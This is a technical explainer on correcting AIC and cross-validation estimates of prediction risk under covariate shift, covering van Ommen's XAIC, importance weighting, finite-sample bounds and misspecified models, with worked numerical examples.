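# Estimating prediction risk under covariate shift with information criteria and cross-validation

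## What is being estimated, and why do AIC and ordinary cross-validation miss it?

Under covariate shift, the inputs on which a predictive model is used follow a different distribution from those on which it was trained, while the relation between inputs and output stays the same. Two of the most common tools for estimating how well a fitted model will predict new data are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for the number of parameters to the model's loss on its training data, and cross-validation, which holds back part of the data and tests the model on it. Both assume that the new data will resemble the old. Since about 2000, researchers have studied how to correct them when the new inputs follow a different distribution and nobody has observed the new outputs.

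In *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict financial literacy scores, using OECD PISA data on pupils in Belgium's Flemish region. They then used it to predict scores for pupils in the Walloon region, for whom they had the background and school variables but no scores. The model explained roughly 73% of the variance (adjusted R²) in ordinary ten-fold cross-validation on the Flemish pupils. That figure doesn't measure the model's error in Wallonia, which can't be checked directly without Walloon scores.

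Health systems face the same problem. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) considers a risk model built on a research cohort and meant for all patients in care. Administrative databases hold every patient's inputs, but measuring the outcome may require a specialised assessment that most patients never had. The model's error in the cohort can then differ from its error across the health system, even if the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in both groups. This is because most models predict less accurately for some kinds of patient than for others. If the hard cases are rare in the cohort and common in the health system, the average error is higher in the health system, although the error for each kind of patient is the same. If the hard cases are more common in the cohort, the average error is lower in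 the health system.

### Source, target and loss

The training data come from a source distribution, S, and the model will be used on a target distribution, T. The source data are n labelled pairs of an input x and an output y, while the target data are inputs only. Under covariate shift, in the definition that goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), the distribution of x differs between S and T but the distribution of y given x is the same. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) points out, source data cannot in general determine how well any model predicts on the target if the two distributions may differ arbitrarily.

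The model is a family of conditional densities f(y | x; θ), where θ contains p parameters. Its log loss on an observation is −log f(y | x; θ), the negative logarithm of the probability (or density) it gave to the observed output. For example, the log loss is 0.11 if the model gave that output a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. Maximum likelihood chooses the estimate θ̂ that minimizes the average log loss on the training data. The target risk R_T(θ̂), which the Belgian researchers wanted to know, is the expected log loss of the fitted model on a new observation from the target. R_S(θ̂) is the expected log loss on a new observation from the source.

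What connects the two risks is the density ratio r(x), the target density of the inputs divided by their source density. Multiplying the source density by r(x) turns it into the target density and leaves y given x alone, so

R_T(θ) = E_S[ r(x) · (−log f(y | x; θ)) ],

where E_S is an average over the source. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that 80% of source pupils and 50% of target pupils speak the school's language at home, and that the model's average loss is 1 for them and 2 for everyone else. The source risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 and the target risk is 1.5. The density ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first group and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second. Weighting the source losses by it gives 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 2 = 1.5, as it should. The trick needs every kind of input that occurs in the target to occur in the source as well.

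A model is correctly specified if some parameter value θ₀ gives the true distribution of y given x, and misspecified otherwise. Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that, for a correctly specified model, the expected log loss of a parameter θ at any single input x exceeds that of θ₀ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is never negative. So θ₀ is the best parameter at every x, and therefore under any distribution of inputs, source or target. Shimodaira showed that unweighted maximum likelihood is then the best choice in large samples, even under covariate shift. These results don't carry over to a misspecified model, because the best parameter can depend on the input distribution. For example, the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on which part of the curve the inputs cover.

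In their Belgian study, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues also fitted a version of their model that gave more weight to Flemish pupils who resembled Walloon ones. It did no better than the unweighted version, which they read as a hint that the shift is mild. That may be so, but weighting would also make little difference under a large shift if the model were flexible enough to capture y given x. They make a related point, that predicting individual pupils' scores requires only the relation between inputs and score. In either case, the Flemish error estimate may not hold in Wallonia, because the estimate of a model's risk can need correction even when the fit does not.

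### Curvature and Fisher information

How much does a small error in θ̂ cost? That depends on how sharply the log loss curves around its minimum. For a correctly specified model and θ close to θ₀,

R_T(θ) ≈ R_T(θ₀) + ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ I_T (θ − θ₀).

The first-order term is zero because the gradient of the risk is zero at its minimum. The target Fisher information I_T is the matrix of second derivatives of the log loss with respect to the parameters, taken at θ₀ and averaged over target inputs. The source Fisher information I_S is the same average over source inputs.

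Linear regression is the easiest case. Let y equal xᵀθ plus normal noise with known variance σ². The log loss is (y − xᵀθ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its second derivative with respect to θ is xxᵀ/σ², which depends on neither y nor θ. So I_S is E_S[xxᵀ]/σ² and I_T is E_T[xxᵀ]/σ², the second-moment matrices of the source and target inputs divided by the noise variance. We can therefore estimate I_T from σ² and a sample of unlabelled target inputs.

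If a model has one input, no intercept and σ² = 1, and x² averages 1 in the source and 4 in the target, a slope that is off by 0.1 adds ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005 of log loss per observation in the source and 0.02 in the target. The source information also affects how far off the slope is likely to be, because a more sharply curved training loss gives a more precise estimate. Lin's *Asymptotic Theory and AIC* sets out the standard large-sample theory, in which θ̂ scatters around θ₀ with a covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n when the model is correct. The extra loss in the target therefore depends on the source inputs, which determine the likely size of the estimation error, as well as on the target inputs, which determine how much loss that error adds.

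### AIC, TIC and leave-one-out

The average loss on the training data is too low as an estimate of risk, since maximum likelihood picks θ̂ precisely to make it low. The average shortfall is the optimism. AIC corrects for it with a count of parameters. Akaike's *A New Look at the Statistical Model Identification*, from 1974, defines it as

AIC = −2 log L(θ̂) + 2p,

where log L(θ̂) is the maximised log-likelihood, the sum of log f(y | x; θ̂) over the training data. Dividing by 2n puts this on the scale of a loss per observation. It becomes the average training loss plus p/n, so p/n is AIC's estimate of the optimism.

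This penalty is right in large samples if the model is correctly specified. Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC), from 1976, drops that condition:

TIC = −2 log L(θ̂) + 2 tr(K_S I_S⁻¹).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. K_S is the average over the source of the gradient of the log loss multiplied by its own transpose, and I_S is the curvature as before. Both matrices are evaluated at the parameter value with the lowest source risk, because a misspecified model has no true parameter. Under correct specification K_S equals I_S, so K_S I_S⁻¹ is the identity matrix, its trace is p, and TIC reduces to AIC. Even a wrong noise variance makes the two matrices differ. If a regression assumes a noise variance of 1 and the true variance is 2, K_S is twice I_S, and the TIC penalty is 4p instead of AIC's 2p.

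TIC looks like the safer choice, but its trace has to be estimated from the data, and the estimate is noisy. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2022) notes that the fluctuations tend to be large when the curvature matrix has eigenvalues close to zero, meaning that the data barely constrain some combination of parameters. Van Ommen (2014), in *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ*, gives a defence of plain AIC. A badly misspecified model has a worse log-likelihood, and the gap grows in proportion to n while the penalty stays fixed, so AIC eventually rejects the model anyway. This argument supports using AIC to choose between models, but it is less helpful for estimating the expected loss itself.

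Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) needs no penalty. One fits the model n times, each time without one observation, and averages the losses on the observations left out:

LOO = (1/n) Σᵢ −log f(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ̂₋ᵢ),

where θ̂₋ᵢ is the estimate from all observations except the i-th. For that estimate the i-th observation is a fresh draw from the source. The expected value of LOO is therefore exactly the source risk of a model trained on n − 1 observations, as Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, show in a line of algebra. The only bias comes from the one missing observation, which usually makes LOO very slightly pessimistic. Correct specification plays no part in the argument.

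For least squares, leave-one-out cross-validation does not require n refits. The error on a left-out observation is its residual from the full fit divided by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ measures how strongly the fitted value at xᵢ depends on yᵢ. An observation with leverage 0.5 has a left-out error twice its residual.

### Three different errors

AIC and LOO estimate different risks. The in-sample error is the expected loss on new observations with exactly the training inputs but freshly drawn outputs. Drawing new inputs from the source gives a second error, and drawing them from the target gives a third. Van Ommen uses "extra-sample" for the error on inputs that may differ from the training inputs.

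In regression, AIC is meant to estimate the in-sample error. With known noise variance, it equals RSS/σ² + 2p plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. Dropping the constant and multiplying by σ²/n gives Mallows' Cp, RSS/n + 2σ²p/n. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, recall that for least squares the average gap between training error and in-sample error is exactly 2σ²p/n, whatever the inputs. Cp adds this gap to the training error but makes no adjustment for new inputs. Van Ommen objects that AIC tests a model on "new output data, but old input data".

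The difference is easy to calculate for a correct linear model with p = 20 normally distributed inputs of mean zero, no intercept, and noise variance 1. Suppose every input has twice the standard deviation in the target that it has in the source. The expected squared error is 1 − p/n on the training data, 1 + p/n in-sample, and, by a formula of Rosset and Tibshirani for normal inputs, 1 + p/(n − p − 1) on new source inputs. On target inputs it is 1 + 4p/(n − p − 1), because doubling the inputs doubles the effect of a wrong coefficient and quadruples its square.

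| Where the loss is measured | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Estimator that aims at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.80 | 0.980 | none needed |
| Training inputs, new outputs | 1.20 | 1.020 | AIC, Mallows' Cp |
| New source inputs | 1.25 | 1.020 | LOO |
| New target inputs | 2.01 | 1.082 | neither |

(Halving these figures and adding 0.92 converts them to log losses.) With 1,000 observations the in-sample and source errors agree to three decimals, because the gap between them shrinks like p²/n². Using AIC as if it estimated error on new inputs therefore does little harm for ordinary purposes when p is small relative to n. But the error above the noise is four times as large in the target as in the source at either sample size, and more training data will not change that factor.

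In-sample and source error can also differ from each other. In simulations with 100 observations and 50 inputs, Rosset and Tibshirani found that their formula was accurate for normal and uniform inputs but fell well below the true value for long-tailed ones. When they fitted a linear model to a curved relation, new inputs added bias that LOO includes and Cp omits. The two errors differ most for models with enough parameters to pass through every training point. In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) show that such a model's error above the noise level can shrink to zero on new source inputs while its in-sample excess stays at σ², because the model reproduces the noise in the training responses.

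LOO still estimates risk on the source rather than the target, however large n becomes, because its held-out observations come from the source. Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, simulated this by fitting a lasso (a regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero) to 100 training observations with 50 inputs and varying the spread of the test inputs. Cross-validation predicted the test error well when the training and test inputs had the same spread, but much less accurately when the spreads differed.

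### The risk of this fit and the average risk

R_T(θ̂) is the risk of one particular fit, so it depends on the training sample. Averaging it over all training sets of size n gives the expected risk of the fitting procedure. Someone about to deploy a model presumably cares about the risk of their particular fit, but the usual estimates are not much use for that, even without covariate shift.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for least squares with normal noise of constant variance, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the true error of the fit, given the inputs. This is because the estimate depends on the outputs only through the residuals, the true error depends only on the estimated coefficients, and the residuals and coefficients are independent given the inputs. The estimate therefore carries no information about whether this fit has a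 higher or lower error than other fits from the same inputs. Running cross-validation on someone else's data set, with the same inputs and different outputs, would be just as informative about your own model. The same holds for Mallows' Cp. In a simulation of the same size as the example above, with 100 observations and 20 normal inputs, cross-validation came closer to the average error than to the error of the fit at hand.

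The difference between the risk of the particular fit and the average risk hardly matters when the number of parameters p is fixed and the sample size n is large, because it is smaller than the sampling error of any estimate. It matters when p is a sizeable fraction of n. If p and n grow in proportion, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the true error of the fit goes to zero.

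The corrections for covariate shift also estimate an average. Xu and Tibshirani define the error on target inputs as an average over the outputs that might have been observed at the training inputs, and van Ommen's extra-sample error also averages over these outputs. Cross-validation estimates an error that is averaged over the training inputs as well. In this literature, an unbiased estimate of target risk is unbiased for an average of R_T(θ̂), and the risk of any single fit may be lower or higher than that average.

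Two corrections turn the source estimates into estimates of that average. The first keeps the training loss and changes the penalty. Half of AIC's 2p accounts for the loss that estimation error adds on new data. Van Ommen's extra-sample AIC (XAIC) recomputes that half for the target, replacing one p with a trace term that compares the target curvature I_T with I_S. It requires target inputs and a model that is at least roughly right. The second correction is importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV), which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. It keeps LOO but multiplies each held-out loss by the density ratio at its input, as in the school-language example. IWCV tolerates a misspecified model, but it requires the density ratio, and a few observations with very large ratios can dominate the result.

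## How does a second-order expansion correct the AIC penalty?

AIC's estimate of the optimism, p/n per observation, is the sum of two equal parts. One half, p/(2n), corrects for the noise that maximum likelihood fits in the training outputs, and does not depend on the target inputs. The other half is the loss that the error in θ̂ adds on new data, and it must be recalculated for the target inputs. The derivation assumes a correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters, fitted by ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood to n source observations.

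### Expanding the target risk

The starting point is the earlier expansion of the target risk around θ₀, now applied to the estimate:

R_T(θ̂) ≈ R_T(θ₀) + ½ (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ I_T (θ̂ − θ₀).

The expansion has no linear term because θ₀ is the best parameter at every x. Van Ommen, whose proof adapts the standard derivation of AIC, points out that this step relies on correct specification. If θ₀ merely minimized the source risk, the gradient of the log loss at θ₀ would average to zero over source inputs but generally not over target inputs.

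The quadratic term depends on how θ̂ scatters around θ₀. Write ℓₙ(θ) for the average log loss of θ on the training data. Maximum likelihood makes the gradient of ℓₙ zero at θ̂, and a first-order expansion of that gradient around θ₀ gives

0 = ∇ℓₙ(θ̂) ≈ ∇ℓₙ(θ₀) + I_S (θ̂ − θ₀), so θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ −I_S⁻¹ ∇ℓₙ(θ₀).

The gradient ∇ℓₙ(θ₀) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero and covariance K_S, the matrix from Takeuchi's criterion. Its own covariance is therefore K_S/n, which equals I_S/n because the model is correct. Multiplying by I_S⁻¹ on both sides gives the covariance of θ̂:

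I_S⁻¹ (I_S/n) I_S⁻¹ = I_S⁻¹/n.

For a random vector v with mean zero and covariance C, the average of vᵀAv is tr(AC). (Each term of vᵀAv is an entry of A times a product of two components of v, and the average of that product is an entry of C.) Taking the average of the quadratic term in this way yields

E[R_T(θ̂)] ≈ R_T(θ₀) + tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n).

With a single parameter, the trace is the ratio of the two curvatures. In the earlier one-slope model, where x² averaged 1 in the source and 4 in the target, estimation error adds 4/(2n) to the target risk and 1/(2n) to the source risk.

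### Expanding the training loss

The fitted noise requires a similar expansion, this time of the training loss around θ̂, where its gradient is exactly zero:

ℓₙ(θ₀) ≈ ℓₙ(θ̂) + ½ (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ I_S (θ̂ − θ₀).

This uses I_S for the curvature of the training loss, which it approaches as n grows. Now average both sides over training sets. On the left, θ₀ is a fixed parameter that does not depend on the data, so its average training loss is simply R_S(θ₀). The quadratic term on the right averages tr(I_S I_S⁻¹)/(2n), and since I_S I_S⁻¹ is the identity matrix, this is p/(2n). Hence

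E[ℓₙ(θ̂)] ≈ R_S(θ₀) − p/(2n).

The target distribution appears nowhere in this equation, so covariate shift leaves this half of AIC's penalty as it was. Putting the two results together gives

E[R_T(θ̂)] ≈ E[ℓₙ(θ̂)] + [p + tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)]/(2n) + [R_T(θ₀) − R_S(θ₀)].

The last bracket is the difference in irreducible loss, the loss that even the true parameter incurs because x does not fully determine y. It is zero in a regression whose noise has the same distribution at every input. It may be nonzero in other problems, such as classification when the target has more borderline cases. Unlike the penalty, it does not shrink as n grows.

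If the inputs do not shift, I_T equals I_S, the trace is p and the last bracket is zero. The correction is then p/n, as in AIC.

### Van Ommen's theorems

Multiplying by 2n puts the estimate on AIC's usual scale. Van Ommen's criterion is

XAIC = −2 log L(θ̂) + p + κ, with κ = (n/n′) tr{ I(θ₀ | X′) Cov(θ̂ | X) }.

X is the set of training inputs, X′ is the set of n′ target inputs, and I(θ₀ | X′) is the Fisher information summed over the target inputs. κ is the trace term for these particular inputs, and it approaches tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) when both samples are large. The difference in irreducible loss is missing because his Assumption 2 requires the true parameter to have the same average log loss on the training and target inputs. His Assumption 1 is that the model is correctly specified.

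Theorem 1 states that, under these assumptions and the usual regularity conditions (a smooth likelihood, a unique best parameter, an asymptotically normal estimate), XAIC is an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the extra-sample error. For a Gaussian model with known variance, if the truth is Gaussian with the same variance, it is exactly unbiased at any sample size. The log loss is then a quadratic function of the coefficients, so the Taylor expansion has no remainder, and the covariance of the least-squares estimate is exactly σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The noise variance cancels:

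κ = (n/n′) tr[ X′ᵀX′ (XᵀX)⁻¹ ].

Calculating this requires only the two sets of inputs and no outputs. That gives XAIC an advantage over Takeuchi's criterion, whose trace is a noisy estimate. Van Ommen notes that XAIC has no more variance than AIC for fixed inputs. Logistic regression is slightly harder because the curvature at x depends on the true parameter, which must be replaced by θ̂, but it still requires no target outputs.

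The correction is exact with κ but not with its large-sample limit, and the difference can be considerable. In the earlier example, 20 normal inputs have twice the standard deviation in the target, and the model is fitted to 100 observations. The limit, tr(I_T I_S⁻¹), is 80. The penalty on the squared-error scale is σ²(p + κ)/n, so using 80 for κ gives an expected error of 0.80 + 1.00 = 1.80, but the true value is 2.01. The average of κ over training inputs is 4np/(n − p − 1), or about 101, which gives the correct 0.80 + 1.21 = 2.01. With 1,000 observations, the limit gives 1.080 and the average κ gives 1.082.

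The same effect occurs without covariate shift. In this example, κ averages 25.3 on new source inputs, whereas AIC uses 20. Van Ommen's Proposition 3 shows that, for linear models with random inputs, each added input raises the average of κ by more than one, except in a trivial case. AIC therefore understates the error of large models by more than that of small ones. His 2014 paper concluded that ignoring the test inputs leads to the selection of overly complex models. The later version, a chapter of his 2015 thesis *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, says that it "can sometimes" do so. The weaker claim is better because the bias goes to zero as n grows.

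Usually the noise variance is unknown too. Theorem 2 covers this case for linear models, with an exact penalty of

k + κ + (k + κ)(k + 1)/(n − k − 1),

where k = p + 1 counts the variance as a parameter. The variance also adds 1 to κ, because an error in it costs the same at every input. The final term arises because the fitted variance tends to be too small, and dividing the squared errors on new data by it inflates their log loss. Setting κ = k turns the expression into the penalty of AICc, the standard small-sample version of AIC. Van Ommen accordingly calls the new criterion XAICc and recommends it for other models as well, though there he has only the good record of AICc to go on.

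Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, derived the same penalty by direct matrix algebra, without a Taylor expansion. They studied Gaussian models with correlated observations, such as repeated measurements on the same patients or climate readings to be interpolated onto a finer map. For new observations that are independent of the training data and have the same noise variance, their correction is p/n + (κ − p)/(2n) = (p + κ)/(2n). Their general formula also contains half the logarithm of a ratio of noise variances, which is the difference in irreducible loss for Gaussian outputs that Assumption 2 sets to zero.

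### A line fitted in one place and used in another

Suppose that y = a + bx plus normal noise with known variance 1, and that we fit both coefficients to 100 source observations. The inputs are normal with variance 1, and their mean is 0 in the source and 2 in the target. With σ² = 1, each information matrix is the average of a matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, x²). In the source, x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so I_S is the identity matrix. In the target, x averages 2 and x² averages 2² + 1 = 5, so I_T has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5). Because I_S is the identity, the trace term is the trace of I_T, 1 + 5 = 6.

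The second term of the penalty is 6 with the shift and would be 2 without it, so the penalty is 2 + 6 = 8 in XAIC and 2 + 2 = 4 in AIC. The expected excess log loss is 6/200 = 0.03 in the target and 2/200 = 0.01 in the source. When σ² = 1, squared error is twice the log loss plus a constant, so the expected excess squared error is 0.06 in the target and 0.02 in the source.

One can check this without any information matrices. The variance of the fitted line at x is about (1 + x²)/n, which is 0.01 at x = 0, 0.05 at x = 2 and 0.17 at x = 4. Its average over the target inputs is 0.06. (Allowing for the randomness of the training inputs raises this to 0.0616.) The same calculation for other targets gives:

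| Target inputs | Trace term | XAIC penalty | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 (no shift) | 2 | 4 | 0.020 |
| Mean 0, variance 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 0.0125 |
| Mean 2, variance 1 | 6 | 8 | 0.060 |
| Mean 4, variance 1 | 18 | 20 | 0.180 |

Covariate shift can lower the penalty as well as raise it. The target with variance 0.25 is easier to predict than the source because its inputs lie where the fitted line is estimated most precisely.

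The training error averages 0.98, so the average XAIC estimate of the expected squared error in the target is 0.98 + 0.08 = 1.06, compared with 1.02 for AIC. But the training error varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.14. For someone who wants to know the error of this one model, XAIC removes a bias much smaller than the noise in the estimate. The correction matters more when p/n or the shift is larger, and in comparisons between models, where much of the noise cancels.

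If the noise variance is unknown, k is 3 and κ is 7. The exact penalty is then 10 + 40/96 = 10.4, compared with 6.25 for AICc. With 20 observations instead of 100, the two penalties are 12.5 and 7.5.

XAIC also sets a stricter threshold for including the slope. In this example, the intercept-only model has an XAIC penalty of 2, so the slope must lower −2 log L by more than 6 to be included, compared with more than 2 under AIC. It isn't clear that the stricter threshold is right, because if the true slope is not zero, the intercept-only model is misspecified and its penalty no longer follows from the derivation.

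### What makes the trace term large

If I_S is invertible, one can choose coordinates for the parameters in which I_S is the identity matrix and I_T is diagonal. The trace term is then a sum of p ratios, one for each direction in parameter space, of target information to source information. Without a shift, every ratio is 1. A ratio is large when predictions in the target depend heavily on a combination of parameters that the source data barely determine.

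Comparing the two populations one input at a time can miss such combinations. Suppose a regression without an intercept has two inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both source and target, so that this comparison shows no shift. The correlation between the inputs is 0.99 in the source and 0 in the target. Source data determine the sum of the two coefficients well, because the inputs nearly always move together, but contain very little information about the difference. The ratio of target to source variance is 0.5 for the sum of the inputs and 100 for their difference, so the trace term is 100.5 instead of 2. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, estimation error alone doubles the squared error in the target.

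An obvious shift can also leave the penalty unchanged. In a linear model, the information matrices depend on the inputs only through their means, variances and covariances. If these are the same in source and target, the trace term stays at p, even if the distributions differ greatly in other ways.

The trace term depends on the model as much as on the shift. Van Ommen shows this for linear models by expressing the inputs in a basis that is orthonormal on the training data, so that each new variable has a mean square of 1 and the average product of any two is zero. κ for a single target input is then the squared length of that input, or equivalently n times its leverage, computed from the training data. Training leverages always sum to p, so κ averages p over the training inputs, and AIC can be calculated without further information about them. In the line example, with target inputs centred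 on 2, the trace term is 6 for a straight line, 23 for a quadratic and 71 for a cubic. Ordinary AIC adds 2 for each extra coefficient, but XAIC adds 18 for the quadratic term and nearly 49 for the cubic one, because small errors in these coefficients grow quickly outside the range of the training data. Van Ommen also suggests calculating κ separately for each new input and letting the choice of model vary with it, which he calls focused AIC (FAIC).

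When the source data do not determine some direction, its ratio is infinite. This happens if an input is constant in the source but varies in the target, or if the correlation in the two-input example is exactly 1. The matrix XᵀX then has no inverse. A better penalty would not help, because two parameter values that give identical predictions for every source input fit the training data equally well, yet their predictions can differ by any amount in the target.

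### Finite samples and the best any method can do

The expansion describes large samples, but it doesn't specify how large they must be, and it describes an average over training sets. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a bound that holds for a finite sample and for most individual fits. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

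R_T(θ̂) − R_T(θ₀) ≤ c · tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(p/δ)/n,

provided that n exceeds a threshold. The proof leaves c as an unspecified constant, so nobody can use the bound to put a number on the target risk. It does confirm that the trace term governs the excess risk of maximum likelihood outside the large-sample limit.

The theorem has three main conditions. The gradient and curvature of the training loss must converge to their expected values at the usual rate. The third derivative of the log loss must be bounded on target as well as source inputs, which limits the error of the second-order expansion. The training loss must have only one local minimum. Linear regression satisfies all three, and the third derivative of its log loss is zero.

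Ge and colleagues analyze a linear regression whose p inputs are independent standard normals in the source and have mean vector α and variance s² in the target. The trace term is ‖α‖² + s²p. For one input with a mean of 2 and s² = 1, this is 4 + 1 = 5, the slope's share of the 6 in the line example. Apart from constants and logarithms, the threshold on n grows in proportion to p for a small shift of the mean and to p³ for a very large one. With 20 inputs, p is 20 and p³ is 8,000. Their threshold for logistic regression is higher, with a factor of p⁴, but they say it may not be tight because it comes from a proof designed for many models at once.

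In the logistic example, the target inputs are the source inputs moved a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the outcome. The true probabilities have the same distribution as before, so a model that used θ₀ would do equally well in the source and the target. The trace term nevertheless grows like p + r², because maximum likelihood doesn't use the fact that this direction is irrelevant. It estimates a small nonzero coefficient for the direction, and moving the inputs far along it multiplies that error.

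Ge and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound, a limit on the worst-case performance of every possible estimator. For any estimator based on the n labelled source observations, however it uses the input distributions, every small neighbourhood of parameters contains true values at which its expected excess risk is essentially at least tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n), once n is large enough. The conditions are similar to those of the upper bound, but also require both information matrices to be positive definite and to vary smoothly with the parameter. Since maximum likelihood attains tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n) in large samples, no method can improve on it by more than a factor of 25 throughout such a neighbourhood. So for a correctly specified model, unlabelled target inputs are valuable for estimating the target risk but can do little to reduce it.

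Neither result requires a bounded density ratio, a common assumption in work on covariate shift, because unweighted maximum likelihood never uses the ratio. The target distribution enters only through I_T and the condition on third derivatives. In the line example, the density ratio exp(2x − 2) is unbounded, but the trace term is 6. The trace term remains finite even when source and target do not overlap. For a line with source inputs uniform on [−1, 1] and target inputs uniform on [2, 3], it is 20. This calculation assumes that the relation stays linear from 1 to 3, which no source data can test.

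Weighting the fit by the density ratio worsens target prediction when the model is correct. In Ge and colleagues' analysis, the trace term for a fully weighted fit is never smaller than tr(I_T I_S⁻¹), and their bound for the weighted fit does require a bounded ratio. In the line example, the weighted trace is 6e⁴, or about 328. By large-sample theory, the weighted fit would need about 55 times as many observations as the unweighted fit to predict the target equally well. For linear models with constant noise variance, Zhang and colleagues show that, given the inputs, ordinary least squares has the lowest expected target error among all averages of fits weighted by powers of the density ratio, at any sample size.

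### Results since 2025

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which the source data leave some directions undetermined. It allows several parameter values to fit the source distribution equally well and assumes that the true one is the simplest, for instance the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. The method adds a penalty on complexity to the training loss. If the true parameter is simpler than the other values that fit equally well by a fixed margin, the excess risk is again of order tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n up to logarithmic factors, plus a term of the same order that grows as the margin shrinks. The 2023 bound is the special case in which no other value fits equally well.

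If the equally good parameters form a continuous surface, I_S has no inverse, and the trace term as originally defined is infinite. They replace the inverse with a pseudoinverse, which inverts I_S in the directions that the source determines and is zero in the others. This makes the trace finite, but only because of the assumption about simplicity. In the example of a squared penalty, the true parameter has to be zero in every undetermined direction. As evidence that simple solutions generalize, they trained a small network to copy points near four corners of a cube, and it also copied points near the other four. Networks that they deliberately trained to behave differently at those other corners had larger weights. That is suggestive for networks of this kind, but it gives a user with a constant input in the source no way to check whether its coefficient is really zero. (The second term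 of the bound also shrinks a little more slowly than 1/n in this case.)

Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, study a method that combines an estimated density ratio with a preliminary regression model, so that accuracy in one can compensate for errors in the other. For correctly specified parametric models, they give a bound of order tr(I_S I_T⁻¹)/n plus p divided by the number of target inputs. Source and target are swapped relative to tr(I_T I_S⁻¹), which would suggest that a more spread-out target is easier. But the constant in front increases with the square of the largest estimated weight, which can outweigh the smaller trace.

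A more serious problem is their claim that the bound holds however inaccurate the two preliminary estimates are. If the estimated ratio is close to zero everywhere, the method fits the model to the preliminary predictions on the target inputs, and if those predictions are wrong, the fit will be wrong with any amount of data. Their more general theorem is safer because its bound includes the product of the two estimation errors, which is small if either estimate is good, although the other terms shrink more slowly than 1/n. There is little reason to use the method when the model is correctly specified, because ordinary maximum likelihood achieves the 1/n rate without a density ratio.

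The trace term also appears in a rule by Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) for combining fits with different amounts of weighting. Their criterion starts from the distance between the predictions of a combined fit and those of the fully weighted fit, averaged over target inputs, rather than from the training loss. It then adds a penalty for the noise that the two fits share. For ordinary least squares, this penalty is 2σ²κ/n, twice the amount that estimation error adds to the target risk. If the linear model is correct and the second moments of the target inputs are known, the criterion is exactly unbiased for the excess target error, apart from a constant that is the same for every combination. It can therefore rank the candidate fits, but it does not estimate their target risk because the constant is unknown.

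## How does the correction change when the model is wrong?

XAIC assumes that one parameter value is best for every input. A misspecified model has no such value, so ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the one that fits the source inputs best on average. If the target inputs lie in a different region, that value may fit them badly, and more source data will not correct this.

### An error that does not shrink

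Write θ_S for the parameter value with the lowest source risk. The ordinary fit approaches θ_S as n grows, and expanding the target risk around it gives

R_T(θ̂) ≈ R_T(θ_S) + gᵀ(θ̂ − θ_S) + ½ (θ̂ − θ_S)ᵀ H_T (θ̂ − θ_S),

where g and H_T are the gradient and curvature of the target risk at θ_S. For a correct model, g was zero and R_T(θ_S) was the lowest target risk that any parameter could reach. For a misspecified model, g is generally not zero, so some other parameter value would do better on the target. The last two terms vanish as n grows, but R_T(θ_S) stays where it is.

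A slight curve in the true relation is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that y equals 0.1x² plus normal noise with variance 1, and that we fit a straight line. As in the earlier line example, the inputs are normal with variance 1, and their mean is 0 in the source and 2 in the target. Over the source inputs x² is uncorrelated with x, so the best line is flat, at a height of 0.1. Its misfit, the average squared distance between the line and the curve, is

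0.01 × E_S[(x² − 1)²] = 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

Over the target inputs, the misfit of the same line is

0.01 × E_T[(x² − 1)²] = 0.01 × 34 = 0.34.

The best line for the target is 0.4x − 0.3, and its misfit is only 0.02. A straight line can describe the target about as well as it describes the source, but the ordinary fit doesn't find the best line for the target. The gradient g is −0.4 for the intercept and −1.2 for the slope, so raising either slightly would lower the target risk.

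With 100 observations, the expected squared error in the target is about 1.41, of which 1 is noise, 0.34 is misfit and 0.07 is estimation error. XAIC's estimate averages 1.08, because the training error averages 1.00 and the penalty adds 0.08. With 10,000 observations, the expected error is 1.34 and XAIC's average estimate is 1.02. A penalty of order 1/n cannot close this gap, because the gap does not depend on n. Takeuchi's matrix K_S allows for misspecification, but using it in place of the Fisher information would raise XAIC's estimate at n = 100 by less than 0.01.

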